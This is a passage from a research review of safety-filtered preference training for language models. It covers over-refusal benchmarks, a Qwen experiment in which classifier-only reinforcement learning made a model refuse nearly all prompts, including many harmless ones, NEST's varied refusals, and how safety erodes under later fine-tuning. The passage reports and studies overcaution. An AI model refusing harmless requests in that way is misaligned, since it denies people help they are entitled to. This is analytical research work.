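The researchers also trained OLMo with nine combinations of the reward limit and the share of pairs kept. All nine models scored higher on diversity than the instruct model, with scores from 6.30 to 7.43. They produced between 20 and 27 harmful completions, and three produced more than the instruct model's 25. The setting in the main results had both the highest diversity and the fewest harmful completions. If the researchers chose it from this sweep, the main results probably overstate its safety a little, but the diversity gain hardly depends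 on the choice.

Safety had little influence on which checkpoint of each model they kept. They saved several during training and chose the one with the most varied responses to 100 held-out prompts, provided that its safe-response rate was no more than 15 percentage points below the instruct model's. If the instruct model scored 99%, a checkpoint could pass with 84%. The classifier that had filtered the data also judged safety here, so this check would miss whatever the filter missed. Almost any checkpoint would pass anyway, because the held-out prompts were ordinary Dolly prompts.

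The experiment shows that a model can train on safety-filtered pairs and become much more varied, with no sign of a large loss of safety under greedy decoding. The filter removed very little data, so this result doesn't extend to a filter that discards a large share of it. It is still unknown whether the filter protected safety at all, or whether it made the models refuse some harmless requests.

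Repeating the Dolly runs without the filter would take few resources, but it would probably show little, because only 1% or 2% of the candidates would change. A more informative comparison would use prompts like the one about the barking dog, which have several good answers and several dangerous ones. The researchers could train models with and without the filter, sample each model repeatedly, and compare the variety among the safe answers as well as the number of unsafe ones.

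## Uniform refusals and refusal of harmless requests

A refusal is the response most likely to pass a safety classifier, because "I can't help with that" contains nothing dangerous whatever the question was. A useful answer to a sensitive but harmless question has to discuss the sensitive subject, so the classifier is more likely to block it by mistake. Filtering can therefore unintentionally raise the share of refusals in the training data, and a model trained on that data may start to refuse harmless requests. Separately, its refusals of harmful requests may become nearly identical, which seems to make them easier for later training to undo.

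### How a gate can leave only refusals

The question "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" is harmless, and a good answer could prevent an accident. In this invented example, a model gives sixteen responses. Fourteen name products that give off toxic gas when mixed, and two are refusals. If the classifier labels any response that mentions making toxic gas as unsafe, it blocks all fourteen useful answers, and refusals rise from 12.5% of the original responses to 100% of those that remain.

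Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. If a reward model has ranked them by helpfulness, the three filtering rules turn the same mistake into very different training data:

| Rule | Pairs kept | What the pairs train the model to prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-only | 1 | One refusal over the other |
| Contrast | 0 | Nothing |
| Swap | 29 | A refusal over a useful answer (28 pairs), one refusal over the other (1 pair) |

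The safe-only and contrast rules discard the useful answers, but the swap rule trains the model against them. Reversed pairs like these could have added to SafeDPO's over-refusal on XSTest. The contrast rule would also keep the 28 harmful pairs if the ranking had put safety first.

ReDiPO would discard the prompt, since it requires at least ten surviving responses. That avoids the bad pairs, but the model is then not trained on this kind of question.

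If a less extreme classifier passes each useful answer with 10% probability, refusals still make up 59% of the surviving responses, according to the conditioning formula. If the errors are also independent, 23% of prompts like this one will have only refusals left.

A developer could add a separate check for refusals and use it to drop refusals of harmless prompts. The classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has such a check. Its 4-billion-parameter version found 98.4% of the refusals in a test set called WildGuardTest, but about 17% of the responses it labelled as refusals were not refusals. The filter would also have to identify which prompts are harmless, and a classifier that flags an answer for mentioning toxic gas may well flag a question for the same reason.

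### Measuring over-refusal

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test prompts that a model refuses. It excludes harmful prompts because a refusal rate on a mixture of the two would combine correct refusals with mistaken ones.

XSTest scores its dangerous-looking harmless prompts separately from its unsafe ones. It needs the unsafe prompts because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones. There are only 250 harmless prompts, so a refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of almost 4 percentage points.

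OR-Bench is much larger than XSTest and consists of machine-written prompts that seem harmful but aren't. Researchers often use its hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, which even strong models tend to refuse. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal rate on XSTest and a high one on OR-Bench.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" takes little compute but misses polite refusals that don't contain them. A language model can classify the whole reply, although its labels aren't perfectly stable.

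Small changes in over-refusal can affect a lot of people, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a model receives a million requests, of which 0.5% are harmful. Cutting its unsafe responses to harmful requests from 10% to 5% prevents 250 unsafe responses. If the same change raises over-refusal by one percentage point, it adds 9,950 needless refusals, or about 40 for each unsafe response prevented. That might be worthwhile if the unsafe responses are instructions for building a weapon, but not if they are only mildly rude.

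### What a model learns when only safety counts

The Qwen Team tested an extreme case in which a safety classifier provided the entire training objective. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, many of which disguise the request. A response received a reward of 1 if Qwen3Guard rated both its reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 otherwise, so a bare refusal could receive the maximum.

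Their alternative also used a reward model that scores helpfulness. If $h$ is that score, the mixed reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,\,h) & \text{if the response is unsafe}\\ \min(-5,\,h) & \text{if it is a refusal}\\ h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Refusals score at most −5 and unsafe responses at most −10, so a safe answer scores higher than a refusal unless the answer is very poor.

The team evaluated the models on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts, using two judges other than Qwen3Guard. These are the results without step-by-step reasoning:

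| Training | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% |
| Classifier only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% |
| Mixed reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% |

With the classifier alone, the model learned to refuse nearly everything. The team published a single refusal rate, 96.6%, without saying which prompts it covers. If it covers all 2,210 prompts, the model answered about 75, so it refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless ones (64%). If it covers only the harmless prompts, the model refused 96.6% of those.

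This would hardly have shown up in the usual tests of ability, which don't focus on sensitive questions. Scores on mathematics, coding and science questions changed by less than a percentage point, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a test of general requests, fell by only one point.

The mixed reward avoided the collapse, but the measured loss in safety depends on the judge. WildGuard put the mixed-reward model's safe-response rate 2 points below that of the classifier-only model, and Qwen3-235B put it 13 points below. The classifier-only model's plain refusals are easy to judge, which may be why the judges agreed about that model. The mixed-reward model mostly gave fuller answers, which leave more room for disagreement.

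This is the most direct evidence that optimising for a classifier's "safe" label can produce a model that refuses almost everything. It probably overstates the effect of a gate, because reinforcement learning keeps searching for responses with higher reward, whereas a gate filters a fixed set of responses once. The training prompts were also all harmful, so the classifier-only model never lost reward for refusing too often.

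### Refusals of harmful requests sound alike

Refusing a harmful request is usually right, but models tend to word their refusals in very few ways. In their work on NEST, Zhang and colleagues gave 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared the first five words of each response. The most common opening accounted for about 1% of the responses to normal instructions and over 20% of those to harmful ones. Half of Llama's responses to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording between responses, was also much higher for the harmful instructions, so the similarity went beyond the opening.

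Zhang and colleagues argue that later training can easily overwrite repetitive refusals, because a model can learn to output one fixed sentence without learning much about why the request is harmful. The repetition isn't bad in itself, since a user with a dangerous request doesn't need variety.

In one experiment, a model was trained on three kinds of response to harmful prompts: a fixed refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, and responses written for each prompt. It learned the two fixed responses at about the same speed, reproducing both almost perfectly within roughly 100 steps. It never matched the wording of the responses written for each prompt as closely, but this is partly a result of the test's design, because a model can't be expected to guess the exact words of a new response.

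At the start of training, the gradient (the direction and strength of the push on the model's parameters) had a size of 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an arbitrary fixed sentence, 26.2 for a fixed explanation of why the request was harmful, and 7.3 for responses written for each prompt. The model had to change much less to produce the prompt-specific responses, which were closer to what it would have written anyway.

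That is the reasoning behind NEST's explanatory refusals. To test how much safety survived later training, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary instructions after training them to imitate different kinds of response to harmful requests. The table shows the share of responses to AdvBench requests that a language model judged harmful before and after this fine-tuning.

| Model | Fixed refusals | Instruct model's responses | NEST |
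|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 47% → 64% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 18% → 73% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42% → 80% | 38% → 69% | 35% → 61% |

Models trained on fixed refusals did worst in every case, but even the best model gave harmful responses to 59% of the requests after fine-tuning on harmless data. A separate run on school mathematics problems similarly lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests, from 61% to 16% for the model trained on fixed refusals and from 68% to 34% for the NEST model.

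### How NEST chooses preference pairs

The DPO version of NEST is closer to a safety gate. It samples 50 responses to each prompt from the model. A reward model gives each response a helpfulness score $r$, and a second model gives it a harm score $c$, which is negative for safe responses. The chosen response is the safe one with the lowest product $r\times c$.

The multiplication works against bare refusals, as the barking dog example shows (with new invented scores):

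| Response | Helpfulness $r$ | Harm $c$ | $r\times c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Vague advice | 0.5 | −3 | −1.5 |
| Refusal | −1 | −4 | 4 |
| Sedative | 3 | 5 | Not eligible |

The refusal is the safest response, but its helpfulness is negative, so the product is positive and the refusal ranks last. The method chooses the diary response and rejects the most harmful one, here the sedative. If none of the 50 responses is harmful, the method instead rejects an unhelpful one, so the model can learn to avoid a refusal. The swap rule would never reject a refusal paired with an unsafe response.

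This protects useful answers only if they pass the harm threshold. In the cleaning products example, if the harm model made the same mistake as the classifier, only the two refusals would remain, and NEST would have to select one of them.

If no response passes, the method skips the prompt. With a threshold of 0.1, it skipped 34% of the prompts for Alpaca-7B and about 11.5% each for Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. The model never gave an acceptable answer to these prompts in 50 tries, so they may be where it most needed training.

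Zhang and colleagues compared NEST with ordinary DPO on the preference pairs included in PKU-SafeRLHF. They again tested each model on AdvBench before and after fine-tuning it on harmless instructions.

| Model | Pairs | Harmful after DPO | Harmful after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Dataset | 0.06% | 75.4% |
| | NEST | 0.19% | 71.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | Dataset | 66.3% | 86.8% |
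| | NEST | 58.1% | 84.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | Dataset | 7.6% | 48.5% |
| | NEST | 3.5% | 45.8% |

NEST made Alpaca and Vicuna safer straight after DPO, but not Mistral. Mistral's rates, from three runs on 520 requests each, correspond to one harmful response in total with the dataset's pairs and one per run with NEST. These are too few to tell which was safer, so the paper's claim that NEST was consistently better across all three models is too strong for this stage.

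After the later fine-tuning, all three NEST models gave harmful responses less often than the models trained on the dataset's pairs, by 2 to 4 percentage points. But only Mistral lost less of its safety with NEST. Alpaca's rate of harmful responses rose by 26 points with NEST and by 20 with the dataset's pairs, and Vicuna's rose by 42 and 41. The Alpaca comparison is a little unfair to NEST, because the model trained on the dataset's pairs already gave harmful responses to two thirds of requests, so its rate had less room to rise.

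The gains may also have little to do with the helpfulness score. In a separate comparison on Alpaca, the researchers took the same pool of safe responses and changed only how they picked the chosen one:

| Chosen response | Harmful after DPO | Harmful after later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| NEST's rule | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Most predictable safe response | 14.8% | 58.6% |
| Random safe response | 11.9% | 61.0% |
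| Least predictable safe response | 12.9% | 65.8% |

A random safe response worked about as well as NEST's choice. The most likely source of the benefit is therefore training on the model's own responses, which Wang and colleagues also found to be safest. (The 13.3% is far below the 58.1% that the same rule produced on Alpaca in the main experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

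The last two rows suggest that diversity and lasting safety may conflict. Choosing the least predictable safe responses, meaning those least likely under the original model, lowered safety after later fine-tuning by about 7 points compared with choosing the most predictable ones. ReDiPO also favours unusual responses, but it selects them by meaning instead of probability and trains on mostly harmless prompts. Nobody has tested how well its safety survives later training.

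### More natural refusals didn't reduce over-refusal

Zhang and colleagues used XSTest to check whether NEST was safer only because it refused more. They ran this check on the supervised Llama-3-8B models, not on the models trained with DPO. GPT-4o classified each response as a refusal or not, counting polite redirections as refusals.

| Training for harmful requests | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
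|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusals | 9.2% | 76.0% |
| Instruct model's responses | 8.0% | 78.0% |
| NEST | 9.6% | 75.5% |

The NEST model refused 24 of the harmless prompts, and the model trained on fixed refusals refused 23. Repeating the GPT-4o labeling could by itself shift the rates by about a percentage point, so these results are effectively the same. NEST had little effect on which requests the model refused, although it did change how the model refused them.

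This makes sense, because refusing to discuss cleaning products is still an over-refusal even when the model explains itself thoughtfully. The wording of refusals and the decision to refuse therefore need separate tests. Longer explanations may also have a drawback. Zhang and colleagues point out that explaining why an activity is dangerous may tell the user about a hazard they didn't know about.

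### Testing narrow and varied refusals

NEST changes the content, length and style of the refusals together. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested variety more systematically. They kept the same harmful prompts, from a dataset called HEx-PHI, and made four sets of safe responses:

- one fixed sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that"
- ten stock refusals, assigned at random
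- responses that Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt
- the same Qwen responses rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, technical or poetic

They briefly trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B to follow instructions, then trained them on each set. In a second stage, they fine-tuned the models on either unsafe responses or ordinary harmless instructions. They used ShieldGemma, a safety classifier, to measure the rate of safe responses throughout.

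The models trained on more varied responses became safer in the first stage. In the second stage, the models trained on narrower responses lost safety faster, even when both groups started from the same safe-response rate. This happened with both kinds of second-stage data. The researchers repeated the runs with three random seeds.

Their theory describes a "rebound force" that pulls a model back from what it has learned. In the simplest case, where training on one response doesn't affect any other, the force is

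$$-p\sum_i a_i^2+(1-p)\sum_j b_j^2$$

$p$ is the model's probability of giving a safe response, $a_i$ is the share of response $i$ among the safe responses, and $b_j$ is the share of response $j$ among the unsafe ones. A negative value lowers safety. Each sum measures concentration as the probability that two samples are identical.

Suppose a model is safe 90% of the time and its unsafe responses are spread evenly over ten answers. If it has only one way to refuse, the force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. With ten equally common safe responses, the force is −0.08. In a real model, training on one refusal also affects similar ones, so ten versions of "sorry, I can't" should help less than ten different explanations.

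Huang and colleagues present the experiment only as consistent with this account of how safety is lost, because they couldn't measure the forces directly. The theory is less clear about the first stage. In the simple case, narrow data also pull the model more strongly towards safety during training, which makes it harder to see why those models ended up less safe. Replacing stock refusals with Qwen's responses changed the content and length of the responses as well as their variety. All the training was supervised, so the result may not carry over to DPO.

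A safety gate that blocks explanations but passes stock refusals would make the safe responses less varied, and in these experiments less varied responses were less safe and less durable. Developers therefore still have a fairly clear safety reason to measure variety among the safe responses to harmful prompts, as well as among the answers to harmless ones.

### Training on harmless requests that look harmful

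Better classifier labels would help with over-refusal, but they may not be enough. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can refuse harmless requests even after training with correct safety labels. The model still has to generalise from its examples and may learn, for example, to refuse any request about toxic gas.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract "refusal triggers", the cues that a model has learned to associate with refusing. Harmless requests closer in meaning to these triggers were more likely to get a refusal, even after rephrasing. Adding harmless training examples that resembled the triggers greatly reduced over-refusal and preserved most of the defence against attacks. General harmless data matched the triggers less well. The researchers detected refusals mainly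 by keywords, so they may have missed some politer ones.

Preference tuning can use the same idea. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) ran DPO on harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model represents internally as close to the boundary between safe and harmful. This reduced refusals on OR-Bench's test set of about 1,000 prompts more than DPO on randomly chosen prompts from the same collection did.

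These results suggest that good answers to harmless requests that look harmful are both the most useful examples for reducing over-refusal and the ones a safety classifier is most likely to block by mistake. This is an inference from separate experiments, but a developer could check it by calculating the acceptance rate for these answers alone.

An older remedy is POROver, which Karaman and colleagues presented in 2025 and which *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) cites. POROver generates more responses than it needs and uses preference optimisation to improve safety and reduce over-refusal together. Generating extra responses makes it less likely that only refusals pass the classifier. If each useful answer has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that they all fail falls from 23% with 14 answers to about 1% with 42. Extra responses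 don't help if the classifier blocks every useful answer for the same reason.

Other methods do not change the preference data. DCR adds a training stage before safety tuning to help the model distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. SCANS adjusts the model's internal activations while it generates a response. Both could offset some of the safety filter's effects without fixing the filter itself.

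OpenAI took a broader approach in 2025 with safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as the safety rules allow. Safety is judged by the model's answer, rather than by whether it complies or refuses based on how the request looks. For a question with both harmless and harmful uses, the model can then give general information and leave out the dangerous details. As with Qwen's mixed reward, a refusal is safe but not automatically the best response.

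### Safety gains with little added over-refusal

Safety tuning doesn't have to cause much over-refusal. When Kumar and colleagues sharply reduced harmful responses with the contrast rule, over-refusal on XSTest stayed at or below 1.6%. Janiak and colleagues measured false-refusal rates of 1.2% to 2.2% in their tests of preference methods.

The result from Kumar and colleagues is good evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, but XSTest isn't a very demanding test of it. In the SafeDPO experiments, a model trained with DPO on helpfulness labels refused none of XSTest's harmless prompts, so models of this size can clearly achieve a low refusal rate on them. The models that Kumar and colleagues tuned also still gave harmful responses to almost a quarter of harmful requests. If they refused more of those requests, they might also refuse more harmless ones, and a harder set such as OR-Bench would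 be more likely to show this.

The choice of preference pairs can make a large difference even when the rest of the training is the same. Zhang and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 pairs picked from one large pool by several methods. They report a 5.2% attack success rate for DOG-DPO on XSTest, but that figure doesn't measure over-refusal. SDPO, which uses a trial run of DPO to filter out unstable examples, would look like the best method by attack success rate alone, because it brought the rate to zero on three benchmarks. However, it also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak.

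*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites An and colleagues, who also found that several common defences improved safety but led models to reject many harmless instructions.

### Over-refusal in recent commercial models

Developers of the largest models now report both how safely their models handle harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the safe completion rate, the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies allow. A needless refusal breaks no rule against harmful content, so this rate can't detect over-refusal, which OpenAI tests separately. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was also less likely to refuse harmless ones or add unnecessary caveats. The safety prompts came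 from difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the rates don't estimate how often Astra fails in normal use.

Anthropic's results on the trade-off between safety and over-refusal vary by model and subject. According to Anthropic's summary of its tests, Claude Opus 5 gave harmless responses to a high proportion of harmful requests and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. On coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but also some worse responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm, so a model can have low over-refusal and still become less safe on one subject.

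These tests show that a model can improve on both measures, but they can't isolate the effect of filtering preference data because each new model differs from the last in many other ways.

A model can also have a low over-refusal rate while the safety system around it is strict. OpenAI ran its main tests without the safeguards that surround the deployed model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added classifiers that pass some requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers conservatively and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, but said they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't an over-refusal rate, because it includes sessions where the classifiers were right to trigger, and users still get a reply from the other model.

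Anthropic reduced these false positives in Fable 5.1 compared with Fable 5 at launch, but kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking. Its classifiers were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply to use Mythos instead, which is the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those areas.

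A safety classifier is easier to correct when it runs at deployment than when it filters training data. If a deployed classifier blocks too many harmless requests, the developer can change its threshold the same day, but the developer has to retrain a model that has learned to refuse them from filtered data.
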